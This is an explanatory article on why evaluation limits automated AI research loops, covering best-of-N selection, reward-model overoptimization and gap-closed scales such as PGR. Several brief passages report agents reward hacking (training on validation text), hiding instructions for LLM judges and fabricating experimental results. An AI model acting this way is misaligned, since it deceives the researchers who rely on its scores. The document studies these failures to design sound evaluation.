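# Judging the output of automated AI research: why evaluation is the bottleneck, how gains over a baseline are measured, and how to design scoring that search cannot exploit

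## What an automated research loop does and where judgement enters

In an automated research loop, AI agents propose a change, run an experiment to test it, receive a verdict and try again. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to read files and to write and run code, then chooses its next step based on the results. A candidate is anything the loop submits for judgement, whether a training method, a program or a whole paper. The evaluator is whatever gives the verdict, which may be a program, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring), another AI model or a person.

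Machines ran experiments in loops well before language models existed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, goes back two decades to a "Robot Scientist" that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and to software that searched for good neural network designs. Those systems worked within a narrow range of possibilities and usually had a built-in check. A language model can propose almost any change that fits in a code file, but it doesn't come with a built-in check.

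The best-known recent example is autoresearch, a small code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes it as a loop in which an agent changes a language model's training code, runs a fixed-length experiment, keeps or discards the change, records the outcome and repeats the process unattended overnight.

### One turn of the loop

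Suppose a laboratory wants to train a small language model faster. The current recipe takes 60 minutes on one processor to reach a validation loss of 3.30, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. The laboratory gives an agent the training script and a single instruction to reach 3.30 sooner.

The agent proposes a higher learning rate, so that training adjusts the model in larger steps. It edits the script and launches the run. A separate scoring script, which the agent has no permission to edit, records when the loss reaches 3.30. This takes 57 minutes, so the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. It then tries a different batch size, but the run takes 61 minutes to reach the same loss, so the agent goes back to the 57-minute version. By the next day it has tried twenty ideas, kept five and brought the time down to 51 minutes.

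The 60 minutes is the baseline, the result that a new method must beat on the same processor, with the same data and scoring script. Repeatedly changing a candidate and keeping the changes that improve its score is called hill-climbing. The time to reach 3.30 is a proxy. The laboratory wants good models for less money, and it measures the time because a script can do so automatically. A faster time doesn't guarantee a better recipe, since a recipe might reach 3.30 quickly and then stop improving, which would make it worthless for a longer run.

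An agent can also improve its score without doing the task. If it adds the validation text to the training data, the model memorises that text and the validation loss drops sharply. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. It requires no ill intent, because a search that keeps any change that scores well will keep this one too.

Running times also vary by chance. A random number generator sets the order of the training texts and the model's starting values, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. If the laboratory ran its old recipe with five different seeds, the times might range from 57 to 63 minutes, in which case the agent's first "improvement" may have been only random variation.

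A held-out test, used only to check the result after the search, guards against some of this. It might use text from a new source or a larger model trained with the same recipe. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that most automated systems use the same score to steer the search and to certify its result. It cites an analysis of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, where agents submit the solution that scored best on their own validation data. Submitting the solution that scored best on the hidden test instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

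Published loops look much like the invented one. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports a loop that improved three public training recipes with no human intervention during the search. One task was to speed up an image classifier without letting its accuracy fall below a set level. Such systems differ in their rules. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) allows one idea per experiment, makes the scorecard read-only, and ends the search after about 15 experiments without a gain. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) enters the baseline results in the log before the agent starts, then typically lets it run for 50 to 200 iterations.

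### Where someone has to judge

A person or an agent must decide whether an idea is worth running. In the example, the agent decides alone, and a bad choice wastes only an hour. The decision matters much more when one run occupies a cluster for weeks, and language models are not yet good at making it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a test built from 1,099 research proposals, on which twelve leading models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism about whether the proposals were sound.

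A run may finish without having tested the idea. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm among the typical failures. If the agent's edit had mistakenly left the old learning rate in place, the log would still have recorded the 57 minutes as a success for the higher one. Crashes can lead to the opposite error, in which a good idea is dropped because its implementation was clumsy. The loop instructions printed in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) tell the agent to "use your judgment" when a run crashes, and to give up if a few attempts at repair fail.

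Deciding whether a result is better takes judgement as well as arithmetic, because a person chose the rule for accepting changes and the size of the sample. The loop in *TDAD* (2026), which tunes a tool for coding agents, keeps changes that leave the score level, to allow exploration, while *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reverts any change that does not raise the score. Over 15 iterations, the *TDAD* loop accepted four changes, and the share of programming tasks solved rose from 12% to 60%. It scored each version on 5 to 25 tasks, so a single extra solved task could raise the rate by 4 to 20 percentage points. The overall rise is impressive, but any single step in it may be luck.

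The last judgement is whether the gain matters. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents date from early 2025 and current ones are far stronger, so the result is weak evidence of today's failure rate. It still shows that a test can check whether code works without checking whether a project could adopt it.

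None of these checks covers the earlier choice of what to work on. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a given research direction from deciding which questions to consider in the first place. Even with a reliable evaluator, a loop can get very good at answering a question that is no longer worth answering. The agent in the example will keep shortening the run even if the laboratory no longer needs the model.

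### Kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in how much a pass proves. Ding and colleagues rank them by whether a pass means that the claim is true and whether an agent can pass without establishing the claim.

The most reliable evaluator is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

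Program execution is the next level down. The evaluator runs the candidate and either checks its output against tests or takes a measurement, as in the training example. Execution is objective and hard to fake, but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Chen and colleagues put benchmarks on the same level, but warn that any fixed benchmark is eventually gamed. Even without gaming, a benchmark deserves somewhat less trust than a direct measurement, because its score also depends on how closely its tasks resemble the work people care about.

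After that, the verdict is a matter of opinion, given by an expert or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model used as the evaluator, often with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Ding and colleagues place human experts above LLM judges. An agent can mislead either, but it can also hide an instruction in a manuscript that a model will follow. Chen and colleagues cite an early study in which LLM judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. Experts deserve the higher ranking only if they see enough of the work. In one experiment that Ding and colleagues describe, no full task succeeded when people supervised a coding agent by looking only at its visible output, but the work succeeded once the reviewers could see the code.

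The weakest kind of evaluation is a model's assessment of its own work. Chen and colleagues report a study that put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside check. The amount of change in content fell by 55% over the rounds, so the models were mostly rewording. One verification step in the third round was enough to make the content start changing again. Across their survey, they see the strongest self-improvement where the evaluator is strongest, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

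The awkward part is coverage. Proof checkers apply to very few research questions, and opinion applies to all of them.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The tasks divide in much the same way. Leike distinguished crisp from fuzzy tasks in November 2024 in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, a blog on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define both terms in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, success can be verified and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

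People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Human judgement is systematically flawed on others, as when researchers must infer from a batch of test results whether a new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and they are the ones that matter for automated research. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that even this kind of sorting is too coarse. A reader commented on the essay that finer categories are useful in practice because tasks that are hard to check only because checking takes a lot of resources will probably be automated much sooner than the rest.

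Even crisp tasks involve some judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system attacks another to bring out bad behaviour. It yields a count of successful attacks, but somebody had to choose which behaviours to look for, build the setting and decide how to read each transcript. In the training example, the hidden choice is the figure of 3.30.

### How evaluation came to be called the bottleneck

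The claim developed around plans to automate alignment research. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it work out how to align far more capable systems. The plan relied on the idea that research is easier to check than to produce. Carlsmith was more cautious in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and was most hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or formal methods. By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, conceded in *Alignment is not solved* that a good part of a year's research had brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He also argued that many areas of alignment had become measurable.

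In the best-known statement of the problem, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) suggested that "the core bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluation" rather than the supply of promising ideas. It followed a study in which AI agents far outdid a human baseline on one narrow, measurable problem. Anthropic was describing a possible future, and the technical account of the same study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, opens by saying that human researchers are the bottleneck today. Terence Tao made a point similar to Anthropic's about mathematics in 2026, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reported. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, adds a caution from the history of astronomy that confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer, and that until then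 the better theory may predict less accurately than its rival.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no link, and required both to use defensible methods. The first agent found a link with a p-value of 0.0006, which normally counts as strong evidence against chance. The second found no significant link (p = 0.855). This is only one dataset and one pair of prompts, but it shows that an agent can easily produce a respectable analysis for either side.

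Surveys that summer extended the claim to AI research in general. Chen and colleagues wrote that "one bottleneck recurs everywhere: the evaluator". Kong and colleagues put the cost of an automatically generated paper at as little as $15 and described a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or execution records, which an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

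Sources differ on what limits automated research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* holds that agents still perform poorly on open-ended research, which would make good work scarce as well as good checking. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) is about the expense of running evaluations. One public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and testing a single new architecture on one scientific benchmark takes about 960 hours on a high-end processor. The fall in the cost of producing candidates is well documented. The claim that checking has become the main constraint is so far an inference, and it is more convincing for fuzzy work than for tasks like the training run, where a script scores the result.

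### The order of the work

Anyone who sets up such a loop, or has to judge its claimed gains, does best to start by measuring the baseline properly and settling on a ceiling, the best result that seems reachable. In the example, 51 minutes is nearly all the possible gain if no recipe could get below 50, but a modest start if 20 is possible. The next step is to run the old recipe with several seeds to measure the noise, because otherwise the laboratory can't tell which differences are real. When a result jumps far outside the noise, someone has to read the code to find out whether it is a discovery or a hack, and if it is a hack, close the hole before the search resumes. The remaining questions have no score, such as whether a trick that speeds up a small model is worth trying on a large one, and people have to argue those out on the evidence.

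## How the accuracy of the evaluator limits what cheap search can gain

### The pace of the slowest stage

Suppose the agents in the training example's laboratory write 100 candidates a day. The laboratory's one processor can run 24 one-hour tests a day, and its researcher can check the code behind five promising results. The loop then delivers at most five checked results a day, and would still do so if the agents wrote 1,000 candidates a day.

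Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a similar limit on a single project. If writing code takes a fifth of the time, even instant code makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) cites the law in describing an exam-grading program that Weber built in three working days without writing any code by hand. Checking whether each version was correct and did what a teacher needed became the limit on progress. Weber was the developer, user and subject expert, so judging a version took about as little effort as it can. Several defects still got past the tests. In the worst one, edits to one exam appeared in another, and several hundred tests missed it before a person noticed it on the screen. This is a single project described by its own developer, but a team that has to wait for an outside expert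 would presumably lose more time to checking.

The same limit applies to science as a whole. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that filtering works only while the work of checking each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity. The effort of writing a paper used to keep out some of the bad ones, and AI has removed much of that effort without making checking much easier. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 mathematics entries on the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. That is about 12% more than trends in other fields would predict. Their evidence that AI caused the excess is indirect, based on the timing and on which research tasks AI can now do.

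A laboratory with more candidates than it can check carefully has to leave some unchecked or check each one less carefully. Quicker checks are usually less accurate, so the laboratory needs to know how much accuracy matters.

### What an inaccurate judge costs

The simplest loop generates N candidates, scores them all and keeps the top scorer. This is best-of-N selection. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how much it gains when true quality and score are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Both are measured from their averages in standard deviations, a standard unit of spread. The correlation between them, r, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Then:

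expected gain = r × (expected maximum of N normal draws)

This follows because a candidate's true quality equals r times its score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. The remainder averages zero across all candidates, and choosing by score doesn't change that, so it also averages zero for the winner. The winner's true quality is therefore, on average, r times its score, which is the largest of N draws from a bell curve.

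A table from the University of Washington puts that largest draw at 1.54 on average for ten draws and 1.63 for twelve. For larger numbers there is an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. Multiplying by r gives the expected gain in standard deviations of true quality:

| Candidates | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
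|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

If the judge's scores have a correlation of r = 0.5 with the candidates' true effects, a search through 1,000 candidates gains 1.62 standard deviations on average. With a perfect judge, searching 12 candidates would gain about as much. Suppose the candidates' true effects on the 60-minute training run average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The search then saves the laboratory 3.2 minutes on average, compared with 6.5 minutes with a perfect judge. If the judge's error is purely measurement noise, the winner will appear to save about 13 minutes. This overstatement is known as selection bias.

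The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates N, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 about doubles it, as does raising the judge's correlation r from 0.5 to 1 with the same ten candidates. For very large searches, a judge with correlation r needs N^(1/r²) candidates to match a perfect judge with N, or N⁴ at r = 0.5. This formula overstates the number needed in small searches. At r = 0.5, matching a perfect judge with ten candidates takes about 570 candidates, not 10,000.

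Reddy and Karmakar checked the formula by simulation, with 20,000 trials per setting, and the results were within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula's predictions. At r = 0.5 and N = 4,096, selection captured 50.2% of the gain from a perfect judge. The simulation sampled from the same normal distributions that the proof assumes, so it confirms the algebra but does not test whether the formula holds for real judges.

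Drug companies faced this problem decades earlier. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation, although chemists could make and test far more molecules than before. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug screening with the same joint normal distribution. They found that when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients can offset a 10-fold or 100-fold change in the number of candidates tested. The best-of-N formula gives a similar figure: raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 has the same effect as increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to about 11,000. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry's tests became less predictive over time because the good ones led to cures and were then no longer needed.

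A laboratory can sometimes get more accurate scores by testing fewer candidates more times each. Suppose it has time for 1,000 test runs and the judge's errors are random, with r = 0.5 for a single run. Testing 1,000 candidates once each gives a gain of 1.62. Testing 100 candidates ten times each raises r to about 0.88 and the gain to 2.20. Testing 33 candidates thirty times each gives a gain of only 1.98, because there are too few candidates to choose from. Averaging removes only random error, so a judge that always overrates long answers will still overrate them after repeated runs.

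Real judges also break the bell-curve assumption, so they can capture less or more of the possible gain than their correlation predicts. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's program-writing tests, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 captured only 0.32 of the gain a perfect judge would have, because its errors had patterns that selection could exploit. LLM judges of real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but still captured 0.74 with 32 candidates. Their scores were coarse and bunched together, which lowered the correlation, but they put good programs near the top. Replacing ordinary correlation with a rank-based measure cut the typical prediction error for these judges from 79 percentage points to 4, though on only 21 problems. Anyone estimating r for a real loop should therefore check how the judge ranks candidates, especially whether the top-ranked ones are good.

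### When real improvements are rare

Many evaluators only pass or fail a candidate. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates are real improvements, and that the evaluator passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It passes 9 real improvements and about 50 other candidates. Only about 15% of the candidates it passes are real improvements, even though about 95% of its verdicts are right.

Generating more candidates does not raise the share of accepted candidates that are real improvements. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general rule for a system that submits one accepted candidate at random. Its chance of success is that share multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. With the numbers above, the chance of success is 7% after 10 candidates and just under 15% after 50, and it never exceeds 15.4%. Catching all ten real improvements would raise this ceiling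 only to 17%. Reducing the share of other candidates that the judge wrongly accepts from 5% to 1% would instead raise it to 48%.

Iyengar shows the same stall with real data from Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, on a set of mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems. Selecting its most common answer gave the correct one only about 43% of the time, so this rule often missed correct answers that the model had produced.

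The outlook is worse if a false success does damage, for instance by leading a team to build on a result that isn't real. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) includes a model that penalizes wrong answers. In that model, the expected value peaks after very few attempts and then declines, because each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

If a second judge had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would leave about 8 real improvements and 2 or 3 duds, so 77% of the accepted results would be real. But judges' mistakes are rarely independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test got past at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the share of accepted results that are real whenever it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than true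 passes. That happened on the mathematics test but not on a science test. A second check is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first, such as running the code on new data after a model has reviewed it.

No fixed rule for dividing the budget does well in every setting. Iyengar compared fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model, with a method that first measures the judge's error rates on a small batch of candidates with known answers. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting, while the method that measured first stayed within 0.8 points of the best possible choice. Someone setting up a loop can apply the same principle by thoroughly checking a few dozen candidates before scaling up.

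### When more search makes things worse

In practice, more search can make results worse, even though it always helps a little in the best-of-N formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, called overoptimization, in reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then either selected answers that scored well on a proxy or trained a model to produce them. As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

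For best-of-N selection, the gold score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and is about 2.4 when N is 1,000. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain as d grows, so the peak comes at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality began to fall only after more search.

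Ordinary noise cannot produce such a fall. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though the score has to be discounted for the noise. True quality falls only if the judge's errors grow at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. In the training example, a hard enough search will likewise find the recipes that reach 3.30 quickly and then stop improving.

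Later experiments suggest that whether true quality falls as search grows depends on the task and the judge. Reddy and Karmakar had a loop select small programs, using a crude learned judge in one case and running the programs in the other. In a space of about 46,000 programs, the true quality of the learned judge's picks peaked at around 512 candidates and had collapsed by 2,048, while selection by running the programs kept improving. In a space of some ten billion, the quality of the crude judge's picks levelled off instead of collapsing. With a better learned judge, the picks were still improving at 4,096 candidates, though they captured a shrinking share of the available gain (59% by the end).

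A judge's errors do more harm when a model is trained against it than when it is only used to select outputs. When Reddy and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train a model against a fixed reward model, the true reward, measured by running the model's code, fell by 90% while the reward model's score rose. In a second run, they kept updating the reward model with real results for a tenth of the outputs, and the trained model ended with six times the true reward of the first. The choice of which outputs to check also matters. In their larger test, 300 real results for programs the judge had picked improved it more than 3,000 for random programs did. That advantage disappeared on real code with a very weak judge, whose picks were too poor to learn much from.

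All of this can happen without an agent trying to cheat. Reddy and Karmakar had an LLM judge rate 32 honest attempts at each coding problem without running the code. On average, the most overrated attempt at each problem scored 0.53 above its true result on a scale from 0 to 1. Code from a model instructed to fool the judge did not get inflated scores.

More training data for the judge raises the limit, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally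 well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the data, or even to its square root, fitted far worse. The paper's theory also implies a stopping rule in which the amount of optimization (d² in the notation above) grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither captures the cases in which people themselves prefer the wrong answer.

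### What a good evaluator needs, and what it costs

Reddy and Karmakar argue that a good evaluator has three properties. It is sound if its verdicts track the truth, "cheap" if judging a candidate takes far fewer resources than producing one, and robust under optimization if a system trained against it cannot keep getting false claims accepted. They argue that only formal settings such as proof checking, program execution and games now have all three, and that human raters, reward models and LLM judges all stop being robust under enough optimization pressure.

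Even running a program checks only the properties that the test measures. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an automated research loop $50 to build a fast key-value store, a simple kind of database, for their hardware. The store was fast but sometimes lost updates, so a user's saved value could vanish. The written requirements did not fully specify consistency, and speed measurements could not detect the lost updates. In another run, the loop produced a fast design with a timing error between parallel processes that the researchers found only by reading the code.

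Testing was also slow, taking about four hours to evaluate one candidate across different workloads. Testing 100 candidates would therefore take nearly 17 days on one test system, however quickly an agent wrote them. Using fewer workloads would shorten the wait, but the agent would learn less from each test.

Evaluation can take more compute than the thing it evaluates. The 960-hour scientific benchmark from the previous section is an extreme case because it trains the same design 80 times, at 12 hours each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. A version that skips the experiments and grades only the code costs less than half as much, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the results.

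Most of these prices are for a single run. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run but succeeded eight times in a row on only 25%. Running the $40,000 leaderboard mentioned earlier eight times would cost about $320,000.

Evaluators can save money by testing in stages, with a rough test for every candidate and the full test only for the best ones. How much this saves depends on the kind of test. For fixed sets of questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the published savings are only a factor of 2 to 3.5, and for benchmarks that train a model from scratch, no general shortcut exists. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar screen for databases, in which a language model reads each design and discards the weak ones before the four-hour test. They would then require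 a machine-checked proof of correctness for any design that beats the current best. This is still only a plan, and its first stage would again rely on an inaccurate judge.

### Ideas, execution or evaluation

Not everyone agrees that evaluation is what holds automated research back. Some researchers blame weak ideas, and others blame agents that cannot carry an experiment through. The best-of-N formula helps to compare these explanations once it includes the quality of the ideas:

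expected quality of the winner = average quality + r × spread of quality × expected maximum

Better ideas raise the average or the spread, while a better evaluator raises r. Poor execution can lower either N or r, and lowering r does far more harm. If half of 1,000 candidates crash, N falls to 500 and the expected maximum drops by only 6%, provided that the crashes don't fall mainly on the ambitious ideas. If the code runs but doesn't implement the idea, r falls because the score doesn't measure the idea.

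Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, argued that the bottleneck is execution. They cited agents that won medals in only 16.9% of a set of machine learning competitions, and a model that scored 1.8% on the parts of PaperBench that require the code to run. They also had an AI reviewer assess 28 papers written by five automated systems, and it found experimental weaknesses in every one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents. The argument also overlaps with the argument that evaluation is the bottleneck, because Zhu and colleagues use "implementation" to mean the ability to carry out the work that verifies an idea, including debugging and checking results.

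Within months, newer models could run most of their own experiments, at least on well-prepared tasks. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned written ideas into code and ran them on many processors at once. On a task much like the training example, two Claude 4.5 models got a valid result from at least 90% of their ideas. A result counted as valid if the run finished with a score, and other evidence suggests such scores may be unreliable. A paper by He and colleagues cites MLR-Bench, a test of research agents in which about 80% of cases contained fabricated or invalidated experimental results.

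Si and colleagues themselves think ideas are the bottleneck. Their evidence comes from two tasks with clear scores and protected scoring code. In the first, agents improved a standard method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course (68.8%). In the second, the search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. The agents finished far behind on this task even though they had a fairly reliable evaluator throughout.

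More search might not have closed the gap. Only one of the three models, Claude 4.5 Opus, kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on, and the other two levelled off early. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the experimental result as the reward. The average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement, which reduced the spread in the formula. The lay summary of the conference version of *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes consistently producing novel ideas as an open challenge. The models tested are about a year old, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

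The case for ideas is therefore most convincing on crisp tasks with quick tests, such as speeding up a training run. There r is already close to 1, so most of the remaining gain must come from better candidates. Execution matters most in large or intricate systems, where code can finish, score well and still be wrong, as in the database that lost updates. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a safety argument holds, r is low and hard even to estimate, because there is no agreed answer to check the judge against. Better ideas would still help there, but the loop would often fail to identify them.

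Stronger models may ease some of these limits. In Reddy and Karmakar's coding tests, the stronger of two LLM judges held up significantly better as the number of candidates grew. Zheng and colleagues doubt that better models will solve the problem for databases, because vague requirements will stay vague and a more capable agent may find subtler loopholes in them. They also point out that a benchmark takes the same number of hours to run however capable the model is.

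## Setting the baseline and the scale on which a gain is measured

A score alone isn't enough to judge whether a gain is large, so researchers usually place the result on a scale between a baseline and a ceiling. The same experiment can look like a success or a failure depending on which baseline and ceiling they choose.

### The share of the gap closed

The most common scale is the share of the gap closed:

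share = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A result no better than the baseline gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The formula also works when lower numbers are better, because both differences change sign. If the laboratory in the training example treats 40 minutes as the best reachable time, going from 60 minutes to 51 closes 9 minutes of the 20-minute gap, or 45%.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a special case. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model took the place of the people. The researchers trained it on correct labels, then trained a stronger model on its answers, including the mistakes. Separately, they trained the strong model on correct labels. The weak model's accuracy is the baseline, and the accuracy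 of the strong model trained on correct labels is the ceiling.

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and a new training method brings the strong model to 75% using only the teacher's labels. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2. With an extra training term that encouraged confident answers, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

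PGR needs correct labels to set its ceiling, so nobody can calculate it for the problems that motivated it, where people can't tell which answers are right. Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that they checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until later.

Other scales use a different ceiling, a different baseline or no baseline. The table shows a score of 75 on four of these scales, assuming that an earlier published method scored 70 and the best published method scored 85.

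| Scale | Baseline | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | 60 (weak teacher) | 80 (strong model, correct labels) | 0.75 |
| Distance to a perfect score | 60 (weak teacher) | 100 | 0.38 |
| Distance to a human record or published method | 70 (earlier method) | 85 | 0.33 |
| Score divided by the published score | none | 85 | 0.88 |

Dividing the gain by the distance to a perfect score gives the share of errors removed, here 15 of the original 40. This scale requires no ceiling model, but no honest method can reach 100 if some of the test's answers are wrong. A human record is a level that somebody has reached, though later work may pass it. The last scale gives the highest number because it leaves out the baseline, so the earlier method would score 0.82 on it with no new research.

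### When the ratio is unreliable

The smaller the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, the more a measurement error changes the PGR. With the 20-point gap above, misjudging the method's accuracy by one point changes the PGR by 0.05. If the teacher scores 78, the ceiling is 80 and the method gets 79.5, the PGR is again 0.75, but the same one-point error could move it down to 0.25 or up to 1.25.

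The baseline and the ceiling are measurements too. If all three scores have independent errors with the same standard error σ, and the gap is G, the standard error of a share s is roughly:

(σ / G) × √(1 + s² + (1 − s)²)

Under the root, the 1 comes from the method's score, s² from the ceiling and (1 − s)² from the baseline. At s = 0.75 the root is about 1.27. If each score has a standard error of one point, the standard error of s is 0.06 with a 20-point gap and 0.64 with a 2-point gap. With the 2-point gap, the approximation also breaks down because the measured gap could easily be zero. Real errors can be larger than one point. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone.

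A PGR above 1 or below 0 can be valid. In the first example, a method that scores 82 has a PGR of 1.1, which is possible because the ceiling is only the score that one training procedure achieved. A method that scores 58 has a PGR of −0.1 because it is worse than its teacher. PGR becomes meaningless when the teacher beats the ceiling. With a teacher at 81 and a ceiling at 80, a method that scores 79 would get a PGR of 2 despite being the worst of the three.

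*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case. For one pair of models, it reports no PGR on two of its four tests. On a third, a set of school mathematics problems, the ceiling was only 12.6%, so a model with a perfect PGR of 1 would still get about seven out of eight problems wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses accuracy instead of PGR in its main text because the differences in PGR between weak teachers were not informative. Each teacher sets its own baseline, so a higher PGR can come from a worse teacher or a better student.

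A method with a high PGR can also do worse than a simpler one. Suppose the laboratory has a few hundred correct labels, and training the strong model directly on them gives 77%. The method with a PGR of 0.75 reached only 75%, so it was not worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a second ratio for this comparison, the error of the directly trained model divided by that of the model trained on weak labels. A ratio below 1 means that training on the few correct labels would have been simpler and more accurate.

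### What happens when the baseline moves

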